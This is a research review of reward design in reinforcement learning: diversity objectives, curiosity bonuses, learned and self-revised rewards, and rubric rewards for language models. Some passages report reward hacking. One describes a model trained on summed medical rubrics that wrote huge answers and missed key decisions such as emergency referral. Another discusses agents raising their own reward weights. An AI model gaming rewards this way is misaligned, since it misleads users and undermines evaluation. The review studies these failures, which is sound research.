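A designer may want varied behaviour even after training, for example from a language model that suggests recipes. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a bonus for diversity is a poor way to get it. A bonus for randomness gives every answer some probability, including terrible ones. Multiplying reward by diversity can favour worse models. Suppose we draw two answers, average their rewards, and multiply by 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 0, while one that gives a wrong answer half the time averages 0.25.

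GX-Chen and colleagues instead treat diversity as a sensible response to not knowing which reward is right. Their method, ROSA, draws several answers from the model and one reward function from a list of possibilities. It then scores the whole set by its best answer:

J = E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))]

where the Y's are the answers, R is the reward function and E averages over both.

Suppose half of users want a soup and half want a salad, and the model suggests two dishes. If it always suggests soup, it satisfies half the users and scores 0.5. If it chooses between soup and salad at random each time, each user has a chance of seeing the right kind of dish equal to 1 − 0.5², which raises the score to 0.75. If 75% of users want soup, the best policy is to suggest soup 75% of the time. Averaging the two groups' reward functions first would lose this advantage, because with equal numbers of users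 every mixture of soup and salad would score 0.5.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy either of two exactly opposite rewards. With standard training, the model learned nothing because the rewards cancelled out, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another experiment, they trained a language model on maths problems, with separate rewards for correct answers in four ranges of length. Standard training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges without losing accuracy.

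ROSA also worked better than standard training when eight judges scored each maths answer and some of the judges had the wrong solution. These results support keeping several rewards separate until after the model has produced its answers. The designer still has to supply a list of plausible rewards. The experiments involved single responses, so it is unclear how well the method would work over long sequences of actions.

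### When an extra criterion helps

An extra criterion such as novelty is most useful when the task reward is sparse or deceptive, because the agent then loses little by ignoring that reward for a while. A robot that earns points for every patch of counter it wipes already has a good guide to what to do next, so time spent on novelty is more likely to be wasted. Similarly, in a maze without dead ends, closeness to the goal would be a reliable guide at every step, and novelty search would waste trials on irrelevant corners.

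The weight β, which multiplies the surprise bonus, matters most when that bonus competes with the task reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a minute for cleaning and a surprise bonus of 3 points a minute for watching static on a television. With β at 0.1, the static is worth only 0.3 points a minute and the robot keeps cleaning, but with β at 0.5 it is worth 1.5 and the robot stops.

Lowering β works only if the robot has already found out how to earn points by cleaning. Before then, its task reward is 0 wherever it goes, so once it can predict everything else in the house, the static is the best source of reward at any β above 0. This makes a prediction-error bonus riskiest in tasks with sparse rewards, which are also the tasks that most need it. Bonuses for information gain and learning progress avoid this problem because they fade once there is nothing left to learn, but the 2022 survey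 describes both as hard to implement. According to the survey, researchers have mostly tested information gain about the effects of actions in environments much simpler than *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Too much variety can also distract agents that set their own goals. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that an agent in a text-based kitchen made only trivial discoveries if it received feedback on too many detailed goals.

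### Novelty is also one number

Novelty search gives each robot a single score, so a defender of scalar reward could object that its success is no evidence for several criteria. But the score for a given behaviour changes as the archive grows. The robot that ended at (8, 2) scored 78.5 when all the other robots were in the dead end. Once the archive contains robots that ended at (8, 2) and (8, 3), another robot that ends at (8, 2) scores only 0.5. No behaviour can keep the highest score for long, so the search keeps moving to new ones.

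A designer could turn novelty back into a fixed scalar reward by including the archive in the state. This is the same fix used for the task with the two cloths, so novelty search doesn't refute Sutton's reward hypothesis. But novelty search keeps its practical advantage, because the ranking of behaviours still changes with experience.

Another of Lehman and Stanley's experiments helps separate the effect of a changing score from that of a richer description. They ran novelty search in the harder maze but described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal. A robot now scored well for ending at an unusual distance, whether near or far. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when they rewarded closeness to the goal and 39 when they described behaviour by both coordinates. Changing what counted as good therefore helped somewhat even with a single measurement,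 but most of the improvement came from using two. With distance alone, a robot in the dead end looks the same as one equally far from the goal but on the right route.

In every version of this maze, the designer's only goal was for the learner to reach the exit. The experiments therefore fit Silver and colleagues' view that extra signals can serve a single goal, but they also show that a learner may fail if it is rewarded only for reaching that goal.

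## Experiments in which agents choose or revise their own rewards

Novelty search and curiosity bonuses use formulas that a designer fixes in advance, but a reward can also change in response to learning. A search can find a better reward for the next agent, a second network can adjust the reward while the agent trains, or the agent can set itself new goals.

### When the best reward is not the goal

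A designer who wants an agent to eat as much as possible might simply reward it for eating. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether that is the best choice. They distinguish an agent's fitness, a score for its whole life, from the reward it learns from. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life spent learning from the reward r, F is the fitness of that life, and E averages over chance and over the environments the agent might face. A reward that simply pays out fitness is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse than it.

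In the first experiment, a six-by-six grid had boxes of food in two of its corners. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards based on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, closed or half-open (the state just after opening).

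When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward gave 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten, and another 0.1 or 0.2 whenever a box was half-open and the agent was hungry. It therefore encouraged agents to open boxes as well as eat. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a life of 20,000 steps. The best reward still encouraged opening them, so agents practised on empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared.

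Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes. Agents rewarded only for fitness mostly waited beside one box until it closed, which took longer on average than walking to the other. Some rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

The second experiment had three corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent couldn't see it from a distance. The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for exploring,

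1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after 2 steps therefore earns 0.5, and repeating it after 10 steps earns 0.9.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on exploring | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

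The agent rewarded only for eating ate far less than one that moved at random. It planned with a model that treated its current observation as the complete state of the world, so the model kept predicting worms where the agent had eaten before, and the agent got stuck. The best reward did not correct the model, but it gave the agent an incentive to keep moving.

The agents' limits explain both results. In the first experiment, they didn't live long enough to learn the best policy. Singh and colleagues accept that with enough time, a stable world and a learner that is sure to converge, a simple reward for fitness would produce the fittest behaviour. In the second experiment, more time wouldn't have helped, because the agent's model had no record of which corridors it had already checked. Reward shaping, which adds hints that speed up learning without changing which policy is best, wouldn't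 have helped either, because the agent needed a reward that changed its goal.

Singh later co-authored "Reward is enough", which allows an agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal. The worm experiment shows that this difference may have to be large. Fitness and the best reward were still each a single number, but the best reward combined two criteria, and the one that did not measure fitness had nearly seven times the weight of the other.

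### Practising where learning is fastest

Singh and colleagues chose each agent's reward before its life began, but an agent can also choose its own rewards as it learns. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey agents that set their own goals, which they call autotelic. They define a goal as a compact description, such as "the red cup is on the shelf", together with a function that measures progress towards it. That function serves as the reward, so an agent that picks a goal also picks a reward.

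Such an agent needs a way to choose among its possible goals. Many systems use learning progress, which Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, describe as an approximate rate of change of performance. A simple version for task i compares two successive blocks of n attempts:

LPᵢ = |success rate in the latest n attempts − success rate in the n attempts before|

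Suppose a kitchen robot has made 40 attempts at each of three tasks, so that n is 20:

| Task | Successes in first 20 | Successes in latest 20 | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a counter (easy) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stacking plates (learnable) | 6 | 11 | 0.25 |
| Unscrewing a lid that someone has glued on (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should practise stacking plates, the only task on which it is making learning progress. If it chose the task with the most successes, it would keep wiping the counter, and if it chose the one with the most failures, it would keep struggling with the lid. It should still try the other tasks occasionally in case something changes. If it spreads 30% of its attempts evenly over the three tasks and divides the rest in proportion to learning progress, it spends 80% of its attempts on plates and 10% on each of the others. Once it stacks plates as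 well as it ever will, its learning progress on that task also falls to zero.

Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also detects skills that are getting worse. If the robot's cloth wears out and its successes at wiping drop from 20 to 12, learning progress on that task rises to 0.4 and the robot returns to it. Lintunen and colleagues describe a system called CURIOUS that likewise favours goals on which its success is rising or falling.

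However, luck can look like learning progress. If the robot's task is to toss a coin and get heads, it can't improve, but with blocks of 20 attempts, chance alone produces an average learning progress of about 0.13, half its progress on plates. Blocks of 200 reduce this to about 0.04, but the robot then needs ten times as many attempts to detect real improvement.

People seem to choose tasks in a similar way. Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving. In another study, young children told to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, but when invited to make a game of it, they preferred pencils they had to jump for. Gershman suggests that jumping teaches children about their own abilities, though they may also just find it fun.

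### Seeking pleasant surprises

Gershman's two-level agent picks goals by expected prediction error, V − V̂, which is the achievable value minus the expected value. This measure resembles learning progress but keeps the sign. Suppose the robot expects a value of 0.9 from wiping the counter but can achieve only 0.5 with its worn cloth. Wiping then scores −0.4, so the robot avoids it, whereas a robot using absolute learning progress would go back to practise it.

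Gershman prefers signed errors because an agent that is also attracted to unpleasant surprises might spend a lot of time in bad situations. Signed errors also fit evidence that people avoid information that might lower their expectations. For example, people at risk of Huntington disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. Such avoidance could be a serious drawback in a machine, because an agent that overestimates a skill would avoid the practice that could correct its estimate.

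An agent driven only by surprise also has no reason to use a skill it has mastered. Gershman therefore suggests adding some ordinary value:

αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, the robot can stack plates with a value of 0.9 and knows it, and it could fold napkins with a value of 0.7 but expects only 0.2. Napkins score 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and plates score 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the robot practises napkins. Once it correctly values napkins at 0.7, their score falls to 0.35 and it goes back to plates.

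Gershman reports no experiments with such an agent and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. It is unclear how well the method would work with very many possible goals.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Singh and colleagues found good rewards by testing one candidate after another, which is feasible only when the candidates are simple. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, instead trained a neural network to produce the reward. The network takes in the agent's whole history and outputs one number at each step, and the agent learns from that number alone. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total task reward over the agent's life. A new agent then starts from scratch, so only the network carries knowledge from one life to the next.

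In one grid world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there on later attempts. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward, whether or not a count-based bonus was added to the task reward. The bonus kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal.

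In another world, object A was worth between −1 and 1 in each life, C was worth between 0 and 0.5, and B was never worth more than 0. The learned reward made new agents try A and C, settle on the better one and avoid B. When the values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts, the reward began to penalise the agent's current habit a few attempts before each swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster.

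Zheng and colleagues also trained reward networks to improve the result of each attempt rather than the total over a lifetime. These networks did worse in three of the four worlds. Trying an unfamiliar object can lower the score for one attempt but provide information that helps in hundreds of later ones.

A learned reward can also work for agents unlike the ones it was trained with, because it specifies what to achieve and leaves the agent to work out how. It still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, added diagonal moves or switched to a different learning algorithm. Two methods that pass on a policy did badly with reversed controls, but one of them, RL², beat the learned reward with the original controls because its agents already knew how to move around.

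In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues describe an agent, FRODO, that does this kind of learning within a single lifetime. A second network sets the target for each update to the agent's predictions and policy. After several updates, FRODO evaluates itself on new experience using a standard reinforcement-learning measure and changes the second network to improve the result. On 57 Atari games, FRODO learned more slowly at first than IMPALA, a strong standard agent, but eventually reached a higher median score.

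FRODO is closer than Singh and colleagues' agents to what Liu and van der Schaar call intrinsic metacognition, because it revises its criteria while it learns. But its designers fixed the method of revision and the measure that guides it.

### How much curiosity should count

Curiosity can be dangerous for an agent that has to look after itself. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right* (2022), built two grid worlds in which moving cost energy, some squares restored energy or health, and others did damage. The most valuable squares were far from the start, so exploration was useful but risky. They compared a weighted sum with a formula that gives survival priority:

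V = −Σₖ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

Here Vₖ is the expected return on objective k, and cₖ sets its priority. They chose 5 for survival and 0 for curiosity. If both returns are 0, another point of survival is worth e⁵, or about 148, times as much as another point of curiosity. If the survival return rises to 5 and the curiosity return stays at 0, another point of either is worth the same. In a weighted sum, the relative value of a point never changes, so enough curiosity can make up for any loss of energy.

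Over ten runs in each setting, they measured how often the agent's total on each survival objective was clearly negative:

| World | Objective | Weighted sum | With priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 44% of the time | 1% |
| Small | Energy | 97% | 2% |
| Small | Health | 7% | 1% |
| Large | Energy and health combined | 91% | 2% |
| Large | Energy | 97% | 10% |
| Large | Health | 58% | 2% |

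The agent with priorities explored about as well in the large world and found the valuable squares faster in the small one. However, Al-Husaini and Rolf don't state the weights in the sum. The curiosity reward could reach almost 8 points a step, while the penalty for moving was only 0.1, so a heavier weight on survival might have closed much of the gap. The formula still has an advantage over any fixed weights, because it favours survival when the agent is in trouble and curiosity when it is safe.

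Designers normally choose the weight on the curiosity reward by trying many values for each task. In *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, Ziki trained a network to set the weight at every step. The network receives the agent's recent task rewards, curiosity rewards and actions. To train it, Ziki made pairs of slightly different versions of the network, used each version to train a new agent, and shifted the network towards the version whose agent earned more task reward during training.

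The tasks were grid worlds that gave a reward only on completion. Ziki first showed that a fixed curiosity weight that works well in one task can hurt performance in another. The best weight was 0.01 for crossing an empty room and 0.001 for unlocking a door. Agents that used 0.01 on the door task did worse than agents with no curiosity.

Ziki trained the network on those two tasks and tested it on new ones. On tasks that required finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, agents using the network averaged 0.53 out of a maximum just under 1, significantly more than agents with fixed weights tuned for each task. On a task that ended with picking up an object, they averaged 0.28, roughly a hundred times the other agents' score. A version of the network that didn't receive the agent's actions scored only 0.01 and 0.00.

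These are large gains, but Ziki's tuned curiosity agents were a weak baseline because they did no better on the new tasks than agents without curiosity. Ziki suspects they needed more training. All the tasks also came from one family of grid worlds with the same six actions.

### A population that revises its rewards

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes simulated creatures, called Ents, whose rewards change without any score for how well the changes worked. Ents move around a 3D world, eat, reproduce and die. They learn continuously and share a single policy. Each Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven parts: food, offspring, pain and changes in four kinds of possession, including coins.

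Every Ent inherits its weights from its mother, along with a record of how much of each kind of reward to expect by a given age. When it reproduces, it compares the rewards it has earned with that record. If it has earned more from coins than expected, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight on coins and a higher expectation. If it has earned less, both go down. The offspring's rewards therefore encourage them to live more like their mother. Ents with many offspring have more influence on later rewards, which Bailey compares to a majority vote.

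To test this, Bailey gave coins the same reward weight as food, 0.3, and made them useless. The number of coins falling into the world then rose steadily. Ents that spent their time collecting coins ate and reproduced less. With fixed rewards, all 80 populations died out, including those that kept learning and those whose bodies could evolve. When the rewards could change but the bodies could not evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived. The weight on coins fell to about 0.04, and the Ents left many coins on the ground.

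The same rule could also increase a weight. When coins provided energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When coins were mildly poisonous and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived. No population survived a stronger poison that increased quickly, because the Ents died out before their rewards changed enough.

Bailey deliberately started with a bad reward, so the 80 extinctions don't show that every fixed reward would fail. In another test, the weight on coins began at almost zero, and the Ents ignored the useless coins. But a weight fixed at zero would have given them no reason to collect beneficial coins. Revising rewards is most useful when a designer can't predict which things will matter.

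Letting agents affect their own rewards could also encourage reward hacking, since a higher weight on something easy gives more reward for no extra effort. Bailey found no general rise in the weights under stable conditions. The need to survive may have prevented a rise, because a population whose agents rewarded themselves for useless behaviour would shrink.

### What judges the new reward

Most of these systems change the agent's reward or goals while leaving another standard in place:

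| System | What changes | What guides the change |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The reward, between lives | Food eaten over a life |
| Zheng and colleagues | The reward, within and between lives | Total task reward over a life |
| Xu and colleagues | The target for each update | A standard measure of task return |
| Ziki | The weight on curiosity | Total task reward during training |
| Agents using learning progress | The current goal | Rate of improvement |
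| Gershman | The current goal | Expected prediction error |
| Bailey | The weights in the reward | Mothers' experience and number of offspring |

The first four experiments are consistent with the view that one reward is enough, because in each the designers chose a single overall number to maximise, and the agent's reward is revised to increase it. They are evidence against the simpler idea that designers should train an agent directly on whatever they want to maximise. Gershman explains that designers usually keep a separate measure of task performance because a system that learns its own objective could otherwise rate every outcome as perfect.

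Agents that use learning progress don't need an outer task. Colas and colleagues describe the purpose of these agents as building a repertoire of diverse skills. Researchers can judge that repertoire by testing which goals an agent can reach, but the agent itself follows only its rate of improvement. A defender of the single-reward view could point out that this rate is also one number. As with novelty, a designer could make it an ordinary reward by adding the agent's learning record to the state, and Gershman concedes the same about expected prediction error. But the rate isn't tied to any particular outcome. It can be higher for plates than for napkins one week and lower the next, even though neither has become more useful.

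Bailey's Ents are the clearest exception, because no part of the system calculates or maximises an overall score. Bailey judged success by whether the population survived. A defender could call survival the single objective, as in the reply from evolution, but it is a poor guide to how the Ents will behave. In most surviving populations, the Ents largely gave up collecting coins. When coins increased slowly and the Ents' bodies could also evolve, some populations became large groups of small, short-lived Ents that collected nearly every coin. Both kinds of population survived, so a designer who preferred one would have to add another criterion.

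## Language models graded on many criteria

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from one number per answer because a program could check whether each answer was right. No program can do that for a short story or for advice to a worried parent. One substitute is to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, but that model can end up favouring superficial features such as length. Another is to have a language model give each answer a mark out of 10. Either way, a low score doesn't identify what was wrong with the answer.

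A rubric breaks the judgement into separate requirements. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that any scalar reward leaves out some aspects of quality, while a rubric keeps feedback on each aspect. The judge does record this feedback, but in most training a formula turns it into one number before it reaches the learner.

### From a checklist to a reward

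Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write 7 to 20 requirements from it. A judge then checked each requirement, and the reward was

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets requirement j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the requirement's weight. Essential requirements had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and mistakes to avoid 0.9.

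One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven requirements with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula (weight 1), uses the patient's data (0.7) and interprets the blood test (0.3), but recommends the full 780. It scores 2/5.3, or 0.38. An answer that gives the safe dose (1), explains why it is partial (0.7) and avoids overcorrecting (0.9), but shows no working, scores 0.49. The learner receives only the total score, which doesn't show what dose the answer recommended.

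To find out whether rubrics help, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians' rubrics grade. They compared judges that had a rubric with judges that didn't, and tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

| Reference answer available? | Score without a rubric | Score with a rubric |
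|---|---|---|
| No | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Yes | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The largest gap in the table, 12 points, reflects both the rubric and the reference answer. A rubric adds about 4 points when both judges have a reference answer and about 8 when neither does. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which somewhat favours models trained with them. However, training with rubrics also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

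In all four cases, the judge gave a single mark. When given a rubric, it read the whole list before rating the answer from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion, a method that Gunjal and colleagues say may be brittle. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that giving a judge a list improves its grading, but it doesn't test whether a learner benefits from itemised feedback.

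Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, still use a scalar reward but try to lose less information in computing it. Different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward, so they estimate an answer's quality from the pattern instead. Their average score was 1.7 points higher than that of ordinary GRPO.

### A case where itemised scoring did harm

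In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics, using the sum of the verdicts as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training hadn't used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

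After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Training had added up the verdicts on separate criteria, so the model could make up for a missing decision by giving easy advice.

Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. But both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, and they disagreed about science. The damage from training therefore seems to depend on the subject, and may be worst where one decision matters more than everything else in the answer.

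When the judge instead gave one score for the whole list, with the criteria unchanged, the model lost nearly 40% less on the physicians' criteria. As in Gunjal and colleagues' study, a single score from a judge that had read the list was a better reward than a sum of separate scores.

### Tracing failures to lines of code

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* describes a system that gives the learner more than a total. The model receives a request and writes a complete web application. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code without running it, and the reward depends on how far the application gets:

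- It receives 0 if the output has the wrong format or the source code contains serious errors.
- It receives 0.1 if the source code is valid but the judge finds that it would fail when run.
- Otherwise it receives between 0.2 and 1, depending on the rubric.

In the last case, each failed requirement adds a penalty, from 0.35 for a missing core feature to 0.02 for a small flaw in presentation. If P is the total penalty, capped just below 1, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8(1 − P). Suppose a recipe application cannot save recipes, a core feature (0.35), and converts cups to grams incorrectly (0.12). Then P is 0.47, and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.62.

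The judge also quotes the code it identifies as the likely cause of each failure. A program finds these lines and related code, such as the function that contains them or the button that triggers them. Ordinary GRPO applies an answer's advantage equally to all of its tokens. Here, if the application did worse than the average of the eight attempts at the same request, training discourages the tokens in the quoted lines three times as strongly as usual, and those in related code one and a half times as strongly.

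An application can contain a fault and still score above the average, in which case tripling the weight on its faulty lines would reinforce the fault. For these applications, the faulty and related code keeps its normal weight of 1, and everything else gets 1.2.

The researchers tested each part on MiniAppBench, a set of requests for small interactive applications, starting each time from the same model:

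| Training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with failures located in the code | 41.25% |
| The same, but always penalising the located code | 37.00% |

The all-or-nothing reward gave 1 to an application that met every requirement and 0 to any other. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model learns nothing when all its attempts at a request score 0. The graded reward can still rank those attempts, which probably explains most of its 6-point advantage. But the graded reward is also one number, so this advantage only shows that one scalar reward worked better than another. Only the step from 33.00% to 41.25% tests whether it helps to include information that a scalar leaves out, in this case where the failure is.

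Some of that step may come from a change in the total size of each update, since the weights don't average 1. Putting the same weights on randomly chosen lines would separate this effect from the effect of which lines are weighted, but the ablation doesn't include that comparison. The researchers also list only one random seed for training, so luck could account for part of the difference.

The bottom row of the table shows that detailed feedback can hurt training. In that version, training discouraged the code the judge had flagged, even in applications that scored above average. The judge's diagnosis was no less accurate, but it overrode the comparison between whole applications, and the pass rate fell by 4.25 points.

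The gains were also uneven across the benchmark's six categories. Between the start of reinforcement learning and the end of the full version, the pass rate rose in five of them, including Humanities, where it went from 25.53% to 54.29%, but fell in Tools from 31.58% to 24.14%. On a second benchmark, ArtifactsBench, the average score rose from 71.71 to 76.19.

### Moving the credit to test whether location matters

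*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of search agents, includes a comparison much like the one missing from the web application study. The researchers trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. For example, to find the dynasty of the father of Burma's ruler from 1171 to 1174, the model has to identify the ruler, then the father, then the dynasty. The researchers rewarded the final answer and also measured how much of the necessary evidence each search added.

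With a reward for the final answer alone, the agent averaged 51.25 on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Adding the evidence score to the total reward raised this to 52.64. Giving the credit to the search that found the evidence raised it to 54.34. The average fell to 52.22 when Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among different attempts at the same question, which kept the credits' sizes but broke their link to the searches that had earned them.

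The shuffled version did about as well as adding the evidence to the total, so most of the benefit of local credit seems to come from putting it in the right place. This makes it more plausible that location also mattered for the web applications. The effect was much smaller here, about 2 points. These questions also have correct answers, so the result may not carry over to tasks without them. The training seems to have mainly taught the agent to find evidence, since it found more but was not consistently better at answering from a given amount of it.

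### Guiding new attempts with missed criteria

In web applications, the learner benefits from knowing where it failed. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, use the rubric to show it what it keeps missing. For each prompt, the model writes eight ordinary attempts, and a judge checks them against every criterion. The priority of criterion k is

pₖ = wₖ × (number of the eight attempts that miss it)

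where wₖ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a user asks how to store cooked rice. If six attempts fail to mention how soon to refrigerate it, and that criterion has a weight of 5, its priority is 30. A criterion about tone with a weight of 1 has a priority of only 8 even if every attempt misses it. A criterion that every attempt meets has a priority of 0, whatever its weight.

RISE-RL then uses these priorities to produce better examples:

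1. It adds the five criteria with the highest priority to the prompt, and the model writes eight more attempts.
2. The judge grades these on the complete rubric, since fixing one fault can introduce another. RISE-RL keeps only those that score above the average of the ordinary attempts.
3. It removes the added criteria from the prompt and trains the model to produce the successful attempts without them.

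The third step concentrates on tokens the model was unlikely to write by itself. If p is the probability the model gives to a token under the original prompt, the loss for that token is −log(p/(p + 0.1)), multiplied by a weight that grows with how far the attempt scored above the average. Before weighting, a token with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, while one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 2.40. Ordinary GRPO runs alongside this guidance for an early phase, then continues alone.

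Hou and colleagues compared RISE-RL with plain GRPO that used the same rubrics only as a total score. These are averages over eight benchmarks in writing, chat, health and science:

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.24 | 56.19 | 57.49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.12 | 67.19 | 70.52 |

Training on the single number alone, with plain GRPO, produced most of the improvement, about 87% of RISE-RL's gain for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. RISE-RL's extra gain was largest for the larger model in chat (8 points) and creative writing (6 points). Some of the smaller model's extra gains, such as 0.13 points in chat, are within the variation Hou and colleagues saw when they repeated the evaluation.

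RISE-RL also needs extra computing because it generates and grades more attempts. In a writing test with the smaller model, its advantage over plain GRPO shrank but remained when the comparison accounted for this. RISE-RL scored 59.44, while plain GRPO scored 58.22 with about the same training time and 57.68 with the same number of generated attempts.

The choice of criteria also seems to matter. In science, again with the smaller model, choosing criteria with the priority formula led to an average of 63.10, compared with 60.46 for choosing the five with the highest weights and 59.53 for choosing five at random. Most of that difference came from GPQA-Diamond, whose results varied by 2 or 3 points between repeated evaluations, so the difference is only moderate evidence. In writing, adding five criteria worked better than adding one, ten or all of the criteria the model had missed.

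In one health example, all eight of the initial model's attempts omitted a disclaimer and advice to see an obstetrician before travelling. After 300 training steps, RISE-RL's model included both every time, while the plain GRPO model still failed in five of eight attempts. If every attempt misses a criterion, that criterion contributes nothing to the differences between their total scores, so GRPO does not train the model to meet it. Putting the criterion in the prompt produces the first attempts that meet it.

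RISE-RL comes close to metacognitive feedback, because a process monitors the learner's failures and changes which criteria get attention. But the rubric and its weights stay fixed, and people wrote the rule that selects criteria from the rubric.

### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric may stop being useful partway through training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write stories, rewarding them on a single criterion such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

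Motwani and colleagues therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/8. A frozen copy of the original model judges the stories, comparing two at a time on each criterion, and a story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins.

With this method, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps, whereas training on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. To find out which part of the method was responsible, Motwani and colleagues measured how often each version beat the original model:

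| How the judge graded stories | All criteria from the start | One new criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One story at a time | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Two stories compared | 69.6% | 73.9% |

In writing, most of the gain came from comparing stories, and adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with these comparisons. On health questions, by contrast, adding criteria gradually raised the improvement on HealthBench from 8.26% to 13.40% without any comparisons, and comparisons raised it only to 14.60%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can reliably score answers one at a time.

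### How far this is from open-ended learning

In the health experiment, a new criterion was added every 50 steps, but there were only 13, and the last was added after 600 steps. The other training runs were also limited. The web application model trained on 3,626 requests for at most 2,000 updates, and RISE-RL's writing run with the smaller model lasted 280 steps. Each task ended when the model finished its response, and succeeding at it didn't lead to a new kind of task.

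The results are also scores on fixed benchmarks, which can show that a model has improved at known tasks but not that it keeps producing something new. None of these experiments measured whether later outputs would remain unpredictable to an observer who had seen the earlier ones, as Hughes and colleagues' test requires.

People or other models also supplied the standards. For web applications, a language model wrote each rubric following rules from human experts. The choice of judge can matter as much as the list of criteria. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model with five different judges and found that the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge.

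Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) describe a partial exception, POP, in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*. One model with 7 billion parameters writes the questions, answers and rubrics, then grades its own answers. To make grading easier than answering, the model sees a relevant document, such as a medical article, when it writes the rubric but not when it answers. Training on its best and worst answers raised its scores by about 1 to 5 points.

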